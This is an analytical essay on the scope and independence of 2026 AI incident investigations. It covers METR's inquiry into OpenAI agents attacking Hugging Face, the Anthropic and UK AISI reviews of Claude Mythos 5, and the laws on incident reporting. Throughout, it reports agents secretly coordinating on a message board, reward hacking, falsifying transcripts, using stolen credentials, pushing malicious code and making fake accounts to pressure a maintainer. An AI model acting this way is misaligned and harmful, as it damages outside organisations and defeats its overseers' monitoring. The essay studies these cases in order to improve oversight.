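The first six questions resemble those in METR's general proposal for such inquiries. OpenAI asked for the seventh, the only one that directs attention away from the agents and towards a test that other people had designed. The question was still useful because its answer explained why so many agents had looked for a way to cheat.

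The team spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, although METR could always describe the general scope and terms. OpenAI also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, so the team paraphrased others. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the removals they point out.

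The team could read the agents' original written reasoning, which outside investigators seldom see. But it could not query the main model, an internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had cut off access to that model after the incident and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The team also could not search OpenAI's systems, although it could ask for more data.

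The agreement excluded every other subject, including:

- how the behaviour had arisen in training, and how to correct it;
- whether OpenAI's safeguards had been effective;
- how far the security breach extended, and whether agents had attacked anyone else;
- the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems;
- whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances;
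- OpenAI's investigation and its planned remedies.

METR's own proposal was about the tendencies of AI agents, and an investigator who starts there will ask mostly about agents. METR might therefore not have examined the whole company even if OpenAI had set no limits. But the proposal did include training and the wider pattern, which the agreement left out.

### OpenAI's reasons for the dates

Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI chose 26 June as the start because that was when a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory, the internal store from which agents fetched software. OpenAI chose 13 July as the end because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day.

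The end date is well supported, since Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July and the transcripts are consistent with this. Later events could not have caused the attack, but they could have affected the evidence. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained enough control of Artifactory to make altering old messages relatively feasible. The team thought it unlikely that agents had done so, but had no transcripts from those later days to check.

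The start date, 26 June, is harder to justify. Agents gained administrator access that day, which was a serious security failure. But according to OpenAI, an agent had posted the first message to other agents more than six weeks earlier, on 12 May, during training. Before the attack began, the company blocked the weakness that had given agents this access, and the agents then used a different one.

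In practice the period was even shorter, because nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The team saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the software store and erased the old messages. For most of the gap, they had to accept OpenAI's assurance that they weren't missing any critical steps.

### Training and an alert in June

The scope most clearly limited what the investigation could explain about the agents' willingness to work together. An OpenAI researcher told the team that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took instructions from one another. Wijk and colleagues noted this but said that investigating it was out of scope.

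OpenAI followed the same lead by reviewing old training runs. It found that agents had occasionally left notes for each other in shared systems, and that training had reinforced the practice. OpenAI believes the habit came from training with an official collaboration tool. In one training run that contributed to the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but more serious cases rose sharply.

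This difference arose because the team had agreed not to look for the cause, not because of anyone's accident model. The team had already thought of the cause and knew where to look. It is as if the bottling company had let investigators find out that nobody had tested the float, but forbidden them to ask about the maintenance crew.

An investigation's limits on subject matter can also exclude events that fall within the dates it covers. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the software store to exchange messages, but whoever was on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI paused several tests in early July, after heavy use by agents had put the store out of action. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began within days.

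Wijk and colleagues' chronology goes from 26 June to 4 July without mentioning the alert. OpenAI reports the alert and adds that in early July the message board and its significance were not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response. But in May one internal team had noticed agents exchanging messages, and responders had noticed it again in June.

Rasmussen expected investigators to miss normal, deliberate choices like the decision to let the test continue. None of the three groups explained why the staff thought the test could go on, or why the leaders did not learn what the staff knew. OpenAI's report focuses on technical lessons, and the company says it is separately reviewing how it responds when models misbehave in training and testing. It plans clearer rules on who must be told and who may stop a test, which suggests that it considers its response part of the problem.

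OpenAI also reports reassuring results that METR could not check, because the agreement did not let it examine safeguards or the wider pattern. The company estimates that its new system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack reached Hugging Face's systems. It also calls the incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of events. Both claims may be correct, but outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account.

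### How the choice of transcripts affected the findings

Tens of thousands of agents had taken part in the tests, so the team read only a selection of the transcripts. OpenAI chose the first 285 or so by searching for "indicators corresponding to intrusion steps", such as the addresses of Hugging Face's websites.

On their second visit, the investigators tested how much this set covered. They took 15 messages about the attack from the message board and looked for the agents that had written them, but found only three. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 such messages and traced a quarter of them. The search for signs of an attack had therefore missed most of the agents discussing it.

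For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the main message board during the period and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had. Wijk and colleagues describe in an appendix how their understanding changed.

| Visit | Transcripts | What the team could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | Little with confidence, since they did not know how complete the data were |
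| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | How agents reasoned about ethics and what kinds of message they sent, but not how sophisticated their cooperation was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 in all | How the large joint projects developed, and that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts |

In the smaller set, the investigators had seen the word "PHASEONE" in many messages and taken it for a stage in a joint project. On the third visit, they learned that it was an agent's name. One agent with that name had given out hundreds of assignments and was among the main organisers of the cheating.

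The falsified transcripts fit "what you look for is what you find" even more closely. Some agents had learned to make the record of a command show a false result. An earlier, general search for deception missed this. After the investigators came across some examples, they searched specifically for tampering and found at least 96 affected transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases they found were small experiments, although they could not rule out better-hidden ones.

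Comparing the three visits cannot isolate the effect of any one change, because several things changed at once. On the last visit the team had more transcripts, two more days, new searches and more than twice the previous computing capacity. The selection rule is also only part of the explanation. The first list of search terms already included the message board's address, so it should have found many of the agents that the second search found. Wijk and colleagues do not explain why it found so few.

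The investigators do not list the agents' motive among the findings that changed. Their final report concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The agents believed that this program, which marked their tasks, would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating, but OpenAI's version did not do this.

The second selection rule had its own bias. The main evidence for its completeness is that the investigators traced 99 of 100 random messages from the message board to an agent in their data. This shows only how well the transcripts cover that board. The sample would miss agents that attacked Hugging Face without using it. The investigators did find agents communicating elsewhere, and judged from their transcripts that this was a small share.

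A set made up almost entirely of agents that used the board also cannot show why the others stayed away. OpenAI had records of both groups, and by comparing them it found that agents were more likely to join the longer they were allowed to work. This is part of its evidence for naming persistence as a cause. METR's team could see that the participants were persistent, but not whether they were more persistent than the agents that stayed away.

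### A model from the incident reads the evidence

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process). Three people could not read them in six days, so they gave most of the work to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. Sol was also one of the two models in the attack and accounted for about 5% of the agents.

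Wijk and colleagues report that Sol overlooked a large amount of data while preparing an early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second copy of Sol reviewed the case and suggested that the first might have exaggerated the concern, partly because other agents had approved the change.

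The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but they doubted they would have noticed if it had. They thought its summaries might make the agents seem less deceptive or better coordinated than they were.

The team could test some of Sol's work. The transcripts did not give the time of each action, so Sol helped build a method for estimating it. When the team hid known times and compared them with the estimates, the typical error was about 12 seconds. The team had no comparable set of right answers for motives or deception, where Sol's sympathy for the agents would matter most.

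Hugging Face first tried to analyse its logs with commercial models, but the requests were blocked by safeguards, which could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers and which had no part in the attack. METR's team also encountered safeguards against hacking, until OpenAI switched them off. An investigator OpenAI had not invited might have been unable to use Sol at all.

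Nobody has compared the two models on the same evidence, so GLM-5.2 was not necessarily more accurate. A second model from another developer would still have been a useful check on Sol, because the two would be less likely to wrongly rate the same behaviour as acceptable. People could then have focused on the transcripts that the models rated differently.

### Objections to the arrangement, and METR's defence

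OpenAI, the company under investigation, chose the dates, agreed the questions, selected the transcripts, supplied the model that read them and could remove passages from the report. It also commented on the drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. Even if OpenAI acted in good faith, these terms gave it many opportunities to influence the result.

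METR also had its own reasons to be tactful. It depends on good relations with AI companies, and Wijk and colleagues acknowledge worrying that they would discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They say this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. The Swedish investigators who softened proposals they expected to fail had a similar difficulty, but presumably few of them said so in their reports.

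METR's team says it stands by its claims despite these pressures. OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, answered questions openly and brought the team in before finishing its own investigation. The investigators believe this sets a strong precedent.

The sequence of visits supports part of that defence. After the first visit, the team offered OpenAI a choice between supplying much broader data and publishing with a clear statement of what was missing. OpenAI chose the second because collecting the data would take time. The next draft reported that the transcripts covered only a minority of the attack. OpenAI confirmed this and invited the team back to examine a fuller set. METR's freedom to describe the gaps in the evidence may have helped it fill them.

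The defence is weaker on scope, because more transcripts could improve the answers to the seven questions but could not widen the set of questions. METR was free to discuss some of the excluded subjects elsewhere, and its president did so in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), which covers patterns across the industry as well as this incident. Such testimony cannot replace access to OpenAI's training records.

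Disclosure also made these criticisms possible. METR's report states its stop rule, as Ladkin recommends, so readers can see that it omits training because of an agreement rather than a finding.

### Sorting the differences

Some differences between the three accounts have a fairly clear source. Others have several possible sources that nobody can separate.

| Difference | Most likely source | Reason |
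|---|---|---|
| Only OpenAI traces the behaviour to training | Scope | METR's team heard of a possible link but had agreed not to pursue it |
| Only OpenAI reports the alert of 27 June | Scope | The agreed dates included it, but the agreed questions did not |
| Hugging Face at first suspected an outside attacker | Access to records | Its logs did not show who had started the agents |
| Wijk and colleagues counted falsified transcripts only on their last visit | Tools, and perhaps more data | They added a search for tampering when they received the larger set |
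| Wijk and colleagues concentrate on reasoning, Hugging Face on weaknesses in its systems | Expertise, scope or access | The two groups differed in all three |

Expertise is the hardest of these to isolate. METR's team specialised in the behaviour of models and relied on the two companies for some technical details of the break-in. Hugging Face's security staff would naturally look for the weaknesses that had let the agents in. But METR's questions were also about behaviour, and Hugging Face had no transcripts of the agents' reasoning. Measuring the effect of expertise would require giving both teams the same questions and evidence.

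The disagreement about motive cannot be sorted either. OpenAI says the agents were trying to find solutions to their tasks. Fortune (2026) gives the same motive and quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR's team thought most agents cared more about how the scorer worked.

The team's figures are consistent with both views. Sol examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It detected an interest in the scorer in 97 of them, and an interest in solutions or records of earlier attempts in 89. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

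OpenAI had more data, different tools and a familiar category, "reward hacking", which includes stealing answers. It had also drawn on METR's findings. Any of these might explain why it described the motive differently from METR. It published no count of motives to compare with METR's. The motive matters in practice because hiding the solutions would not deter an agent that was trying to find out how its work would be marked.

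The two reports also appear to conflict about tampering. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its scorers or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found false results in transcripts OpenAI had given them, and believed a scorer checking for cheating would have read records like these. The two groups may have meant different logs. Neither scope nor expertise explains the conflict well, since METR's questions covered the subject and OpenAI had read the team's drafts.

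The investigations differ even on simple counts. On the morning of 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. METR's team says the agent quickly found two that worked, while OpenAI says it found 14. Sol may have missed some, or the team may have counted only the first ones the agent tested.

The two estimates of how many tasks were impossible differ more than they appear to. METR's team cites the test's designers, who thought that 30% to 40% of the tasks could not be solved in the intended way. OpenAI counted the tasks that no model had ever answered correctly, and found 22%. If the designers are right, models have given "correct" answers to some impossible tasks. The scorer did not check how models got their answers, so they may have cheated. OpenAI could find out by reading the transcripts of those successes, which were not in the set it selected for METR.

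## Who orders an AI inquiry and who sets its scope

OpenAI set most of the terms on which METR's team examined the attack on Hugging Face. In other 2026 incidents, Anthropic investigated its own models, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, investigated a test it had run.

### A developer investigates its own models

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. An outside firm had built the tests as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

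In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public store of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's live database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target.

Anthropic had disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July and described them as closer to operational failures. Claude kept writing that the internet was simulated, and the company took those statements at face value. By September the company thought this had been a mistake, and it attributed the models' conduct to biased reasoning and recklessness. The models had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real, and they were willing to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

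Anthropic still regards the misconfiguration as a cause and believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as planned. But it treats isolation as one of several layers of defence and argues that Claude should behave properly when the other layers fail. The open connection thus became part of what Mackie called the causal field, the background to the question. Engineers at the firm that built the tests might instead have taken for granted that models sometimes misread their surroundings, and asked who should have checked the connection.

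Anthropic's evidence for its change of emphasis came from restarting Mythos 5 at points in the original transcript, changing what the model saw, and recording what it did next.

| What Anthropic changed | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|
| Added signs that the internet was real, just before the model committed to the upload | Said the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from 11%, but acted against it about as often as before |
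| Added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet | Never continued with the original upload, but looked for a simulated way to do it in 22% of runs |
| Reminded the model, immediately before it acted, to leave other systems alone | Stopped in 90% of runs |
| Gave the same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% of runs |

Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's commands, one at a time. The copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion for only about 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognise the evidence when it had no task to finish.

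The reminders also reveal a weakness in the tests, whose original instructions did not specify which systems the model could attack. A clear rule at the start might have helped, but it is doubtful that one sentence would have been enough, because Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions and the effect of a reminder faded within three turns. A reminder in the middle of a run is not quite the same as an opening instruction, though.

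To find out where the biased reasoning came from, Anthropic examined its training data and its models back to the Claude 4 series. It found examples in training, but they did not become more common as training went on, and it identified no single root cause. It also found that more alignment training, which teaches a model to act reliably as intended, reduced the problem. Leplat and Rasmussen similarly advise looking for points where a change would help, which investigators can sometimes find without knowing the cause.

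A developer can search its own records on a scale that nobody else can, but it still has to decide where to look. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set in which models had also had internet access. Staff discovered that set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, which had not yet begun investigating, and found the fourth incident in it. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

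The September assessment is also evidence that a body that commissions an inquiry does not always get the cause it would prefer. Anthropic could have kept stressing a misconfiguration in another firm's test, but it shifted the emphasis to its own models. It may have been candid partly because it expected METR to read the same transcripts, though nobody can tell how much that mattered.

Outsiders will find it harder to check Anthropic's claims that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use and is not a new kind of misalignment. Anthropic published the full Mythos 5 transcript, so others can examine that incident, but it did not publish the training data or the millions of transcripts behind its wider conclusions.

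The assessment leaves most of the security failure to other documents. TechSpot quotes Anthropic as admitting a "failure of operational security", and the company has since set requirements for partners that test its unreleased models. An investigator using a systemic model would probably have examined the security failure together with the rest of the incident, and asked why neither company had noticed the open connection during runs of 10 to 34 hours.

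### A tester investigates its own test

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, the institute had run a hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent had acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

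In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The project did not accept the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that AISI, in an important difference from Anthropic's own incidents, had connected the models to the internet on purpose. AISI had also switched off their safeguards against hacking to find out what the models could do. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that nobody had told the models to avoid the internet.

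AISI acknowledged that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour. Cyber Daily reports two of them. AISI had set up the task incorrectly, leaving it with no apparent solution, and this pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. AISI had also not told the models to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction.

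In the August report, as Willison quotes it, AISI was also uncertain how far the model had recognised that it was acting against real people. AISI and Anthropic both looked into this and published separate analyses of the model's alignment on 23 October.

| | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | How did failures of alignment contribute, and what are the wider lessons? | What does the behaviour reveal about Mythos 5's alignment? |
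| Main evidence | Simulated replays of the test, the models' reasoning, and their answers about what the test allowed | Transcripts of the nine Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions, one of them studied in depth |
| Models | Mythos 5 and others, from several developers | Chiefly Mythos 5 |
| Main fault found | Invalid reasons for treating real people as simulated, and attacks despite recognising the harm | Severe overreach and dishonesty |

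Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers 43 runs by Mythos 5, nine of which affected real people or organisations. In *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, Arghire (2026) describes the assessment's verdict on the model's conduct as severe.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe AISI's replays in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models behaved similarly, though less markedly. If several companies' models make the same mistake, an explanation based on one company's training is probably incomplete. Anthropic could examine its own training but had less reason to examine its competitors' models.

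Some results from the two organisations are hard to reconcile. In AISI's replays, telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks (AISI, 2026). In Anthropic's September experiments, however, one unambiguous line about a live host stopped the original attack. Both results may be right, since the tests and the wording differed, but a developer that relied only on the September result might trust clear warnings too much.

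They also disagree about why newer models behaved better, although both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models may have been trained better, or they may be quicker to recognise a test. If the second explanation is right, the improvement could disappear outside a laboratory. More simulations may not settle the matter, since a model could recognise those too.

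By October, both organisations were mainly explaining the model's conduct. AISI dealt with its own security separately and reported better isolation and monitoring. Dividing the work made sense because the two problems needed different remedies and experts. But the incident arose from the combination of an impossible task and a reckless model, and two separate inquiries can easily leave readers to work out how these interacted. Replaying the challenge in a solvable version would help measure that interaction.

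### An outsider enters by agreement

METR had proposed a more general arrangement in late July, after the Hugging Face attack, as reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. AI companies would log incidents in which agents acted against their developers' or users' intentions and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead, or at least review, these investigations.

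METR wanted each investigation to describe the misbehaviour and then trace its causes. The description would cover which safeguards were active, whether agents had deceived people or colluded, and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. To trace the causes, investigators would ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. They would also ask whether the developer's planned remedies would work.

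Answering these questions requires extensive access. Investigators would run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. In the most thorough inquiries, they would remove parts of the data and retrain a model to see what changed. METR accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested shorter ones to establish the basic facts sooner.

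The proposal focuses on agents' "motives" and how training and deployment produced them. As in the Hugging Face inquiry, investigators could establish both without learning who approved a test or why nobody stopped it.

Anthropic's September agreement with METR is closer to the proposal than OpenAI's was. METR may examine all four incidents and read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may give it confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks, but the two sides can extend it, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary.

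Eight weeks from any day in September would have ended by late November, but METR does not appear to have published a report on the incidents by early December. The work may simply have needed more time. But the full terms of the agreement do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell what Anthropic is allowed to remove from the report, or whether METR can examine Anthropic's dealings with the firm that built the tests.

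METR's other work at Anthropic gives some idea of what to expect. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but removed nothing.

Anthropic then widened METR's access, announcing in October that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions.

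Anthropic soon used that power on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report on how much AI speeds up the company's research, not on the incidents. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers advance faster.

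Deeper access had therefore left the investigator better informed, but outsiders could check less of its report. METR reduced the problem by listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. If METR traces the four incidents to details of Anthropic's training, readers may again be unable to check the findings fully, because the company considers training information commercially sensitive.

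Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, too many personal ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre with some of them. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the companies they assess, but that rule does not cover friendships or the power to end the arrangement.

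Gyges wrote before the October announcement, but his point about authority still applies. Investigators who depend on a company's invitation can report what the company shows them and say publicly that something is missing, but they cannot compel it to hand over a file.

### What the law requires

The main American and European rules require companies to report certain incidents. They decide what counts mostly by the harm done.

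| Law | Incidents it covers | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Theft of or tampering with a model, or loss of control of one, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours |
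| The EU's AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment | Without undue delay |

Sidhu and colleagues note that SB 53's clause on deception can cover an event before anyone is hurt. But the deception must undermine the developer's controls, show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and occur outside a test designed to elicit it.

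California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research group GovAI. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that no breakout by an AI agent had clearly met the definition by the end of November. The RAISE Act shortens the deadline but uses much the same definition, so it would probably not have changed this. Illinois has passed a law with the same definition and deadline, which also takes effect at the beginning of 2027.

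Such a threshold works as a stop rule applied before an inquiry begins, and luck can determine whether a case meets it. If the maintainer in AISI's test had accepted the malicious code and someone had been hurt, the model's conduct and the flaws in the test would have been the same.

Europe's position is less clear. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, although Fischer and Presta doubt that the Act's definition of a serious incident covers it. The European Commission has said in non-binding guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, which, unlike METR, it could do without an invitation.

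As GovAI points out, the EU rules do not require anyone to order an independent investigation after an incident. They also do not require companies to routinely share the lessons with other developers. A company can therefore comply by reporting promptly, without asking the most important questions about its own decisions.

### Compulsory inquiries and the case for invitations

GovAI's brief, published in September 2026, makes seven recommendations. Three bear directly on which causes investigators can find.

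Developers would have to accept an independent inquiry into any sufficiently serious incident or near miss. GovAI thinks the voluntary inquiries of 2026 produced useful lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited.

Reporting rules would cover near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Sidhu and colleagues found that mature high-risk industries collect such reports systematically, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. GovAI would also include incidents during training, testing and internal use, where all the cases above began.

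**Data preservation.** Rules would specify which records developers must keep, so that transcripts still exist when an inquiry begins.

The remaining proposals would make it easier to identify whose agent caused an incident, protect companies that report early, and require them to fix the failures and share what they learn. The safe harbour for early reports, which GovAI wants governments to try out first, is the most relevant to the usual objection that compulsion makes people less candid.

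That objection deserves weight, because employees who expect a regulator to use their answers against the company may say little, whether by their own choice or on the advice of its lawyers. An invited investigator can talk to engineers informally and follow up a remark the next day. Under the September agreement, Anthropic's staff can share confidential information with METR, and they may speak more freely to researchers than to officials who can fine their employer.

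Anthropic argues that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of its computing resources and training, has commercial value. It therefore prefers to let a few trusted evaluators see the information and publish their reasoned conclusions. These concerns are a good reason to limit publication, but a weaker reason to let the company choose the investigator or the questions, because an official investigator could also keep secrets.

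Inquiries by invitation are sometimes faster, too. METR's team published its findings on the Hugging Face attack four weeks after agreeing terms, whereas Sweden's accident authority took 33 months to report on the death in Solna. Companies left to themselves can be slow, though. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI later apologised for not sharing preliminary findings before finishing its own investigation. Google took nearly two months to disclose that Gemini had hacked three companies in an outside laboratory's test, and did so only after a newspaper asked.

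Companies could also stop inviting outsiders if the reports embarrass them, a worry that affected METR's drafting at OpenAI. A legal duty would remove that pressure for the most serious incidents, since the inquiry would go ahead even if the company disliked the last one. It could still make companies less willing to open their records beyond what the law required.

A government could combine the two by requiring inquiries into serious incidents and leaving companies free to invite outsiders to study the rest. It would still have to decide who sets the questions. The U.S. Department of Energy requires every accident investigation board to examine management as well as the accident. A similar rule for AI would let investigators ask about training, test design and the people who let a test continue, even if the developer preferred to focus on the model.
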